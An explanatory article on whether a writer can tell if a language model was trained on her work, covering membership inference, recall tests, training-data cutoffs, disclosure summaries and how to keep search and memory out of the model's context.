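# Whether a model's training on a user's writing can be detected when the model answers without retrieval or memory

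## What is tested when a model answers from its weights alone?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it by bloggers, novelists and forum users who have never dealt with the companies that develop the models. Developers describe these collections only in broad terms, so a writer usually can't look up whether her work is included. She can instead question the model with web search and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched off. Whatever the model then gets right about her work ought to come from its training. This is a recall test, which asks a model to produce or recognise content from a given document without supplying any outside text.

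Suppose a blogger gives a model her name and the title of an essay she posted about repairing her grandfather's clock, and asks what the essay argues. The model has no retrieval or memory. It replies that the essay is a reflection on craftsmanship and family memory, which would fit a great many essays, and adds that the clock was a Swiss cuckoo clock, when it was actually an English longcase clock. What can she conclude about whether the developer used her essay?

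Real attempts have had equally uneven results. Bownds (2026), a blogger, asked five models about himself. Grok and Gemini looked him up on the web. ChatGPT gave details that no other model had given, including his birthplace and degrees, which Bownds attributed to "genuine deep recall". Another model offered very little, and he thought that made it arguably the most honest of the five. Haas, in *AI as a substitute for thinking*, tried a tool named Are You in the Weights. One model described a blogger who writes cultural commentary and book reviews. Haas took the description as a hit, but the tool had classified it as a probable fabrication.

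### Training, weights and context

Training begins with guessing the next word. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the example is a sentence with its end missing: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are close to random. After each one, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers from which it computes its guesses, so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word or part of a longer one. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, write the probability that a model gives to a whole text as a product of such guesses:

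p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible over the entire collection.

Training on an essay changes the model's weights, but so does training on the rest of that collection, and one essay is a very small part of it. Meta reportedly trained its first LLaMA model on as many as 1.4 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* likewise puts the company's datasets in the trillions. A 2,000-word essay is perhaps 2,700 tokens, or about two parts in a billion of LLaMA's data.

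This long first phase is pretraining. Post-training then turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, reviewers rate several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and further fine-tuning trains the model on examples of appropriate answers. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called mid-training, which uses smaller amounts of higher-quality text. A person's writing can enter at any of these stages.

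Different kinds of writing reach training data by different routes. OpenAI names public blogs and forum posts among its sources, and Anthropic's crawler collects publicly accessible pages unless a site's robots.txt file (instructions for automated visitors) forbids it. Books and articles can also come from datasets that a company buys or licenses, and Anthropic's list of sources includes physical texts. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may train on a consumer's chats if the user has allowed it, has submitted them as feedback or has otherwise opted in. It may also use conversations that its safety systems flag. Before training, it separates the chats that users have allowed it to use from their user IDs. Asking the model what a named customer told it in a chat is therefore a poor test, because the name may never have appeared with the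 text in the training data.

Both companies tell the public that their models do not store text as a database does. This is right in the sense that the model has no file to open when it answers, but text can still survive in its weights. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, so the words had to be encoded somewhere in the weights.

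An answer can also come from the context, which is all the text a model is given when it answers. This includes the user's question, the developer's hidden instructions, and any stored memories, uploaded files and search results. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory. If the blogger's essay is in the context, the model can summarise it whether or not the developer ever trained on it, so she has to keep it out. The weights don't change after training, so they can't contain anything she published after the data collection ended.

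A model can also answer without using the document or any knowledge of it. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of the technology site The Verge, pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT and asked for a summary. His site blocked ChatGPT's browsing tool. Willison (2024) recounts in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article* that the model returned a summary full of made-up details. The blogger's cuckoo clock may also be made up.

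### Membership, recall and influence

People who run a recall test often treat three claims as one. Membership is the claim that the text was in the training data. Recall is the claim that the model can produce or recognise the text's content. Influence is the claim that the model's answers differ from those it would have given if the developer had left the text out.

Whether a text was a member of the training data depends on what counts as the same text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) counts a sequence as a member if it shares at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, with a training document. A shared phrase is enough when n is small, but when n is the full length of the sequence, the document must contain an exact copy.

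A model can be trained on a text without being able to recite it. Cooper and colleagues examined two novels from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used in training Llama 3.1 70B. They fed the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Passages with a probability of at least 1% covered 90.89% of *Harry Potter* and 0.38% of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*. Reproducing a text word for word is harder than answering the blogger's question about what her essay argues, and a model might be able to describe the plot of *Sandman Slim* without being able to quote it.

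A model can also reproduce text from a document it wasn't trained on. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet the model could complete four passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Those passages quote other sources that are widely available online, such as the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Liu and colleagues produced the effect deliberately by collecting sequences that a model could complete word for word, deleting every exact copy from the data and training a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they deleted near matches as well, the share fell to about 1%, so most of the remaining completions had come from close variants. Similarly, a model that wasn't trained on the blogger's own site could reproduce her writing from other sites that quoted her at length.

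Influence is harder to observe, because measuring it requires a comparison with a model trained without the document, and nobody has trained that model. Retraining once for every document would take far too much computing, so researchers use substitutes. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one, which is to train a few models that each omit a whole block of data. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model one step further on a single passage and measured how much the probability of a given answer changed. The passages that raised the probability of the correct answer most were often not the ones that stated the fact outright. Many influential passages only reinforced common names or the type of answer that usually follows a certain type of question.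 The mismatch shrank in larger models with more training, but it means that the clock essay could have changed what a model writes about clocks without the model being able to produce any facts about the essay.

Influence requires membership by definition, but a text in the training data may have almost no influence. If forty other sites reposted the essay, a model might recite it perfectly, yet removing the blogger's own copy from the data would change almost nothing. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) describe a separate, indirect effect in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. Publishing a text can change what other people write, and their writing may then go into the data. A model can therefore bear traces of the essay even if the developer never collected it.

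The blogger wanted to know whether her essay was in the training data (membership), but her question tested whether the model could recall it. A wrong answer could mean that the essay was never in the data, that it left too faint a trace, or that the model held the content but could not retrieve it in reply to that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that this last kind of failure is common even in leading models, for facts taken from Wikipedia.

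### How often the test is wrong

Zhang and colleagues treat the question of membership as a hypothesis test. They imagine that a developer has collected a text x and then flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The null hypothesis is that the model f comes from the data without x, and the alternative is that it comes from the data with x. The tester computes some number T(f, x) from the model's behaviour and decides on a range of values, S, that will count as a positive result. Two probabilities then describe how good the test is:

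false positive rate = Pr[ T(f, x) is in S, given training without x ]

power = Pr[ T(f, x) is in S, given training with x ]

For the blogger, T might be the number of correct answers the model gives to ten questions about her essay, and S might be six or more. Suppose she could ask ten such questions about each of 200 essays, and knew that the developer had trained on 100 of them and not on the others. These numbers are invented.

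| Correct answers out of ten | Used essays | Unused essays |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 30 | 5 |
| 3 to 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 0 to 2 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

With a threshold of six correct answers, the test has 30% power and a 5% false positive rate. Lowering the threshold to three doubles the power to 60% but raises the false positive rate to 30%, and the test still misses 40 of the essays that the developer used.

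Both rates change with the bar, so researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), which does not depend on it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen used text scores above a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The table gives 10,000 possible pairs of one used and one unused essay. The used essay is in a higher row in 4,950 pairs, and the two share a row in 3,700, which count half. The AUC is therefore (4,950 + 1,850) / 10,000, or 0.68.

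*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods of membership inference, which are statistical tests that guess whether a text was in a model's training data from the model's behaviour on that text. It used models whose training data are fully public. The best methods averaged an AUC of 0.68, which is a realistic figure for such tests.

It is less clear how useful such a score is to someone making an accusation. Meeus and colleagues reached almost the same AUC, 0.678, with a test for academic papers, but at a false positive rate of 10% the test caught only 19.5% of the papers in the training data. Where a wrong accusation would be harmful, researchers measure the share of training texts a test still detects when false positives are held to 1% or even 0.1%, as in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026).

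A high AUC can also come from something other than training. Meeus and colleagues reported 0.856 for books, but later noted that differences between the books used in training and the unused ones might explain it. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. The membership test scored 0.938 on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, but a classifier using only the recordings' acoustics, with no access to the model, scored 0.998.

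Even a table built on well-matched essays would not quite give the blogger the false positive rate she needs. It counts false positives across many unused essays, whereas the formula above concerns one essay and all the models the developer might have trained without it. The two rates can differ widely. If her title and name reveal most of the argument, a model trained without the essay might get six answers right half the time, and the false positive rate for her essay would then be 50%, whatever the rate for the other hundred. To measure her essay's rate directly, someone would have to retrain the model repeatedly without it. Outsiders have neither the data nor the training procedure, and Zhang and colleagues argue that for a large commercial model the cost would be prohibitive even for someone who had both.

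## Could the writing have been in the training data?

Before the blogger questions a model, she can check whether her essay could have been in its training data. The essay needed some route into the data, and it had to exist before the developer finished training. If she posted it after the model came out, she can skip questioning it.

### How writing gets in

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists the training sources for one current model. The text alone is more than 10 trillion tokens. Some of it is from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, collected more, over a period that the company dates from approximately March 2013 to May 2026. Other companies gave OpenAI access to private datasets, and its partnerships can include archives that are not on the open web. Vendors and hired professionals wrote some material for OpenAI.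 The company also used conversations from products such as ChatGPT and text generated by its earlier models, including GPT-5.5.

A blog post would most likely enter the training data through a web crawl. If the blogger had also sold the essay to a magazine, it could be included with the magazine's archive, under an agreement she knew nothing about. An unpublished manuscript could enter in fewer ways. The most obvious is that the writer, or a friend she had sent it to, pasted it into a chat with an AI model.

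GPT-6 Astra could also have learned the essay's argument less directly, through generated text. If GPT-5.5 had learned the argument and repeated it in text that OpenAI then used to train GPT-6 Astra, the newer model could have picked it up even if the essay itself was not in its training data.

### What keeps it out

A crawler can collect an essay that is never used to train a model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of several open datasets cut down Common Crawl. The Pile, a collection of about 800 gigabytes used to train several early open models, includes web pages from only 22 of Common Crawl's 3,679 chunks, picked at random. A page in just one chunk had about a 0.6% chance of selection. C4, another widely used collection, is a cleaned-up copy of the April 2019 dump. Its makers removed documents containing obscene words, boilerplate or code, so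 a single swear word could have excluded the clock essay.

OpenAI says that it filters its data for quality and safety but does not give the rules, so the blogger can't check her essay against them. It also filters out some personal information, which could remove her name but leave the essay. A question that identifies the essay by its author would then be a poor test.

Site owners can try to keep crawlers away with a robots.txt file. OpenAI says GPTBot is designed to obey these files and to avoid paywalled and password-protected pages. OpenAI also applies GPTBot opt-outs to public web datasets when it has the information to do so. Anthropic says its crawler, ClaudeBot, also avoids password-protected pages.

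A robots.txt file only covers the site it is on. RefinedWeb, a large set of web pages, excluded everything from wikipedia.org because its developers expected to combine it with a cleaner copy of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it, taken from other sites that had copied them. The clock essay could likewise have entered the training data from a site that reposted it, even if the block on the blogger's own site worked.

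Deduplication removes repeated text. Anthropic lists it as one of the steps that make a model less likely to reproduce its training data. If it works as intended, one copy of the essay stays in the data, though that copy may be a repost without the blogger's name.

### Conversations with a chatbot

A writer who has never published anything may have pasted drafts into a chatbot. Whether the developer can train on them depends on the account and its settings.

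According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the company may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user switches off a setting named "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, gives the same rule. Training is off by default for business accounts and for the API, the service through which programmers use the models, but organisations that use the API can opt in to sharing their data. OpenAI also doesn't train on temporary chats for as long as they stay temporary.

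Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that since 25 September 2025, Anthropic may train on Claude.ai conversations unless the user disables the setting. Before then, users had to switch it on. But Anthropic's training notice describes these conversations as chats that the user has "opted into" sharing, so someone who reads only the notice could easily assume that the setting is off when it is on.

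| Account or setting | May the developer train on the chats? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | No, while the chat stays temporary |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Not by default |
| OpenAI API | Not unless the organisation opts in |
| Claude.ai, since 25 September 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out |

Opting out of training in ChatGPT only affects new conversations. If the blogger pasted in a draft in January and opted out in June, OpenAI may already have put the January conversation into a training set. Even then, the draft could only be in the training data of models that OpenAI trained afterwards.

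On a standard form about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ticked "yes" when asked whether it had trained the model on people's interactions with its other products and services, and named ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The preceding question asks whether the company trained the model on interactions with that same model. OpenAI ticked "no", which is unsurprising because the public could not yet use it, but this answer is easy to misread as covering all of OpenAI's products.

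### Records a writer can check

A few models were trained only on public datasets, which a writer with enough storage can search for her work. Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens from several of these datasets. If the blogger found her essay in the Pile, she would know that it was in the training data for GPT-J and Pythia, whose developers used only the Pile. For a commercial model, finding the essay in Common Crawl shows only that the developer could easily have obtained it.

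Developers of commercial models that operate in the European Union have to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the rules. In the summary, a developer has to name its crawlers, the large public datasets it used, and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped. Small and medium-sized companies only have to name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

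Even a complete list would often not help a blogger, because a small personal site could easily fall in the other 90%, and a domain name does not show which of the site's pages the developer kept. In practice the lists are vaguer. Where the form calls for the most relevant domains, OpenAI gives only types of site for GPT-6 Astra, such as "community and general-interest sites", without naming any.

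Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin have been grading the summaries, using the method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives the summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the one for Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. The French company Pleias received an A+ for both on two of its models, so a developer can evidently fill in the form well. The lab had found 80 summaries, and its preliminary check listed 46 models that should have one but apparently do not.

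Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A list of the domains Anthropic scraped might help settle such a claim, but the company's public summary contained no information about them, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*.

Readers can also check the EU form for Google's position on conversations with Gemini, since each developer must disclose there whether it trained on data from people's use of any of its products. The European Commission refers readers to the company's privacy statement for further details. This helps only if there is a summary for the model, and the AI Accountability Lab found one for Gemini 3 Pro but none for Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash.

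California has its own disclosure law, AB 2013. Model Republic's opinion piece *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's document obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law. It also criticizes the law itself for demanding detail about things that matter little.

The most direct evidence tends to come out in lawsuits, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other (discovery). In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 case in which a US federal court held that Anthropic's use of books for training did not violate copyright law. The court relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and did not consider any technical analysis of what the model could produce. A blogger who isn't in a lawsuit can't demand these documents,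 and Ertan and colleagues warn that even a lawsuit may not give access to a developer's training data.

### Reported and effective cutoffs

Most people can check dates more easily than training data. Developers often publish a reported cutoff, the date they give as the end of a model's training data. This can differ by years from the effective cutoff, which is the measured end date of the model's knowledge of a particular source.

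Cheng and colleagues worked out a way to measure the effective cutoff. They used Wikipedia, which keeps the past versions of its articles. They chose about 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they gave a model the first 512 tokens of each version and calculated its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text:

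perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁) ] )

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicts that month's wording best.

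Suppose an article gave a town's population as 48,000 until 2019 and as 51,000 after that. A model whose training data mostly contained the older version would assign a higher probability to 48,000, so its perplexity would be lower on that version. The difference on one article is weak evidence, but the pattern becomes clear over thousands of articles.

News articles rarely change after publication, so for the *New York Times* the researchers compared different articles from each month. Perplexity rises once the articles are too recent to be in the training data, and this rise marks the cutoff. For models whose web data ended in 2020, the rise came early that year, as expected.

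Models trained only on the Pile did best on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its model did best on versions from mid-2019. The model trained only on RefinedWeb, which contains no pages from wikipedia.org, did best on versions from around January 2020.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data. For each Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and kept those that differed from some version of the article by less than 20% of its length. They then matched each of these documents to the monthly version it most resembled. They found two causes.

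The first is that new crawls contain old pages. A Common Crawl dump from 2023 includes many old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016, perhaps on sites that copied an article once and never updated it. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, even though the developers had added a fresh copy of Wikipedia.

The second cause is that near copies survive deduplication. C4's makers meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues found two documents in C4 that shared such a passage and differed only in spacing. Other near copies differed only in citation numbers. Each surviving copy of an old version moves the effective cutoff earlier. Deliberate copying can also move it later, as the Pile included its copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained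 on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp low point at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

This matters if the blogger has revised her essay. Suppose she posted it in 2019 and added a new ending in 2024, but reposts of the original stayed online. A model with a 2025 cutoff might have learned mainly the 2019 version and give wrong answers about the ending.

But she could not use the method to date her own essay. The curves became erratic when Cheng and colleagues used only 50 documents per month, and she has only one essay. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which limits it to open models.

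### Measuring a cutoff with questions

Researchers can also estimate a cutoff from a model's ordinary answers, which lets them test closed models. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions whose answers would have been hard to predict before the event, such as who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and a statistical procedure found the dates at which a model's average score dropped. The researchers compared these dates with the developer's stated cutoff and with the cutoff the model gave when asked.

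| Model | Developer's date | Measured drops | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 | December 2023 |

The last column is the least useful because a model's stated cutoff can be wrong. Grok-4 answered questions about 2024 well, with an average score of about 1.7, but stated a cutoff that was a year too early. A model has no access to a record of its training data, so it generates its stated cutoff the same way it generates any other answer.

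OpenAI's stated cutoff date for GPT-OSS-120B is ten months later than the measured one. (Sources differ slightly on the stated date, and *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists it as June 2024.) OpenAI's date could still be right. The model's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19, so it still got some later questions right. Its data may well have run into mid-2024 but included much less about the final months, since people keep writing about an event long after it happens. An essay posted shortly before a cutoff has likewise had little time to be quoted or reposted.

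Some of the earlier drops need a different explanation. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the February 2023 drop in Claude Sonnet 4 may mark the end of a first round of pretraining. But their results show a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023 for at least eleven models from nine developers, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. Perhaps the questions become harder from that point on.

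Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, asked models 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, sorted by the month in which each fact became public. To check whether later questions were harder, they put the same questions to older models that could not have known the answers. From the first four months of the period they examined to the last four, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 percentage points. The older models' fell by only 3.9, so harder questions explain little of the decline.

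GPT-6 Astra's reported cutoff is 30 April 2026. In the curve that Li and colleagues fitted to its scores, June was the first month at the lower level, so its weights contain some information about May. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that its crawler collected data until approximately May. An essay from mid-May could therefore be in the weights despite the reported cutoff. The gap looks larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a reported cutoff in mid-February and a measured boundary in June. But that boundary is much less stable, and moved between March and June when the researchers resampled their questions.

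A reported cutoff can also refer to different things. Anthropic says Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025 and its training data ends in July 2025. Li and colleagues measured a drop in February, in line with the first date. If the blogger posted her essay in May 2025 and looked up only the February "knowledge cutoff", she would wrongly rule out that Anthropic had used it.

The measured date also depends on the subject of the questions. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of models for use in finance, found that Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the developer's date. But when Pęzik and colleagues tested the same model on news events, they found the first drop in 2023. No one has measured an effective cutoff for small blogs about clocks, and neither date would be a safe substitute.

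Some developers give no overall cutoff date, so only outside estimates are available. *HindsightBench* (2026) estimates cutoffs from a model's behaviour alone and has been tried on 15 models. Gao and colleagues get an estimate of December 2024 from this method for Qwen3.6-35B, whose developer reports no cutoff. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the estimate is July 2025, two months later than the date DeepSeek gives for some of its data.

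### Why the release date is the safer bound

Researchers testing whether models can predict events often rely on a model's reported cutoff to choose events too recent to be in its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns against this. Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may become unreliable, and do not promise that the training data contains nothing later. For example, GPT-4o has a reported cutoff of October 2023, but with a suitable prompt it gave the date of a meeting in November 2023. It may have guessed the date from earlier press reports.

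Post-training is one reason for the gap. A reported cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while the developer collects examples and people's ratings of the model's answers for months afterwards. This later material can mention recent events. It is far smaller than the pretraining data and unlikely to include any particular blog post, but it could include a conversation in which someone pasted the post.

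Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend the release date as the upper bound. Developers train a model before releasing it, so nothing written after the release can be in that version's weights. They make one exception, for the hidden instructions that developers add to a chatbot. The instructions for Claude.ai reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. The model could use that information from its context without any change to its weights.

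The bound is most reliable for models whose weights anyone can download, because the file does not change. Pęzik and colleagues consider the release date less reliable for models available only through their developer's service, since users cannot see whether the developer has replaced the weights. According to Paleka and colleagues, most developers give each version its own name and do not change its weights. DeepSeek, for instance, released a new version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 17 October 2026 and added "1017" to the name. The blogger therefore needs the release date of the exact version she is using.

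For the version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, the dates work out as follows.

| Essay first available | Could it be in the weights? |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Yes, if OpenAI collected it and the filters let it through |
| 15 May 2026 | Possibly, because OpenAI was still crawling after the reported cutoff |
| 20 July 2026 | Possibly, but probably not through GPTBot |
| 20 August 2026 | Very unlikely, but the published dates do not quite rule it out |
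| 10 September 2026 | No |

The answer for 20 August is uncertain because OpenAI states that "some data" was "collected no later than 6 August 2026", which, read strictly, sets no date limit on the rest. The AI Accountability Lab objects to similar wording in Anthropic's summary.

The relevant date is when the words first became available to the developer, which may be earlier than the date on the page. If the blogger posted the essay on 10 September but had pasted a full draft into ChatGPT in March, the draft could be in the data. She may also have made the same argument in an older post. Paleka and colleagues point out that web pages often change while their stated publication date stays the same, so if she has edited the essay, she needs the date of the passage she is asking about.

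If the user has the dates right, anything she first wrote after the model's release can't have been in its training data, so a correct answer about it came from the context or a good guess. An earlier date doesn't show that her writing was included. Her essay could have been online for years before the Pile was sampled and still not have been in any of the 22 chunks selected.

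## How is a recall test run so that the answer can come only from the weights?

If the dates show that the clock essay could have been in the training data, the blogger can question the model, but first she has to make sure that nothing about the essay reaches it except through its weights. This takes some care in a chatbot app, because these apps search the web on their own and gather information about their users from many places.

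### What can reach the context

Web search is the most obvious way for an answer to come from outside the weights. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. The answer "may include citations", so an answer without any could still rest on a search. With search on, Claude can also fetch a whole page if the user pastes its address. The blogger should leave the address out even with search off, since it often contains the essay's title.

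Memory is harder to notice. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. If the blogger has connected her Gmail and once emailed a draft to her brother, ChatGPT can draw on that draft. It may also use the name on her account, which would help it answer who wrote the essay. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below an answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. Deleting the chat in which she discussed the essay may not remove everything ChatGPT has saved about it, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats.

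Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Each project, a workspace for related chats and files, has its own memory, but chats outside the project can use it too unless the user separates them. Notes on the clock essay from a writing project could therefore turn up in an unrelated new chat.

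The system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions) is unlikely to mention a blog post about a clock, but it can change how the model answers, and so whether the test succeeds.

Finally, the question itself is part of the context. "Why does the author leave the clock's fault alone?" gives away most of the argument. Even a hint with no facts about the subject can affect the answer. Paleka and colleagues got GPT-4o to give the date of a meeting held after its reported cutoff by stating in the prompt only that its knowledge ended in November 2023.

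### What the settings switch off

ChatGPT and Claude each have a private mode, described in OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, but neither mode turns off every source of information outside the weights.

| Mode | Switched off | May still reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Personalized" | Saving of new memories | Existing memories, custom instructions, plugins, web results |
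| ChatGPT temporary chat, "Unpersonalized" | Memory, custom instructions, plugins | Web results |
| Claude incognito chat | Memory | Personal preferences, writing styles, web results |
| Claude chat with "Memory" off | Memory, searches of past chats | Personal preferences, web results |

In ChatGPT, the blogger has to choose the "Unpersonalized" option before her first message. Someone who only switches on temporary chat may now be running the test with memory on. Older advice can mislead her, because an earlier OpenAI help page described a temporary chat as starting "with a blank slate", although ChatGPT still followed custom instructions. By late August 2026, Notebookcheck had found the menu with both options on a free account. With "Unpersonalized" selected, OpenAI may still use limited context from earlier conversations for safety in rare, high-risk situations, but a question about a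 clock should not trigger this.

An incognito chat in Claude still has access to her personal preferences, so she should check them for hints such as "I write a blog about restoring clocks." Anthropic says that incognito chats don't use Claude's existing memory, but it doesn't say whether they can search past chats, so she should also turn off "Search and reference chats" in the account settings. Anthropic does say that a chat with "Memory" off doesn't search past chats. However, that chat stays in her history, where later chats can find it. If she showed the model a passage from the essay on Monday, a test on Tuesday could retrieve it.

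Web search is the hardest to rule out. Some versions of the Claude app have a switch for it, but Anthropic's *Enable and use web search* notes that the new version does not. A user can ask Claude not to search, but this does not block searches. The app shows when Claude searches, so the blogger can discard those answers. OpenAI's guide explains how to start a search but not how to prevent one. In business workspaces, according to OpenAI, an administrator can block search even if a user asks for it. The Decoder has described a switch for personal accounts, but with menu names from the time of GPT-4.

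Users of Google's Gemini can also save facts about themselves and have the model look at earlier chats, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Android Authority reports that Gemini's temporary chats leave out personalised responses, connected apps and Gems, which are customised versions of Gemini.

### Why the API is the better place to test

The API avoids most of these problems. Each request contains one or more messages and can also include a system prompt and a list of tools. Web search is one of those tools in Anthropic's API, so the model can't search the web unless the request lists that tool.

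API calls also omit the app's system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that updates to it do not apply to the API. For each current model, Anthropic publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the other versions. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 described extra blocks of instructions for memory, past chats and web search. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist.

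An app user therefore can't record the full context. An API user can save everything she sent, although the developer could in principle add text on its own servers. To rule that out, she would have to run the model on her own computer, but most leading models can't be downloaded.

The app's instructions can also make a model withhold text that it could produce. Under the system prompt that Willison examined, Fable 5.1 must not reproduce passages from books and articles, and must keep declining reworded requests for the rest of the conversation. The app might therefore refuse to continue the blogger's essay whether or not Anthropic had trained on it. Fable 5.1 is also supposed to give short, high-level answers by default, so an open question might get a vaguer reply than the model could give. A model may still refuse without these instructions, because post-training can also teach it to refuse.

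### The steps of the test

A careful test through the API could go as follows.

1. Write the questions, the answers that will count as correct and the pass mark before any model has answered. Otherwise "craftsmanship and family memory" can easily start to look like a correct answer.
2. Try the questions on someone who hasn't read the essay, and drop any that this person can guess.
3. Choose one fixed version of a model and use it throughout. Check which model actually answered, too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards under which Claude Opus 4.8 answers queries on some topics instead.
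4. Send every question in a new request, with no system prompt and no tools. If two questions share a conversation, the second can give away the answer to the first, or the model can build on its own earlier guess.
5. Save each complete request and response, with the date and all settings.
6. Ask each question many times.
7. Do exactly the same for the control texts, which are essays whose status is already known.
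8. Remove the labels, shuffle the answers and pass them to a grader who has the answer key but does not know which texts are the controls.

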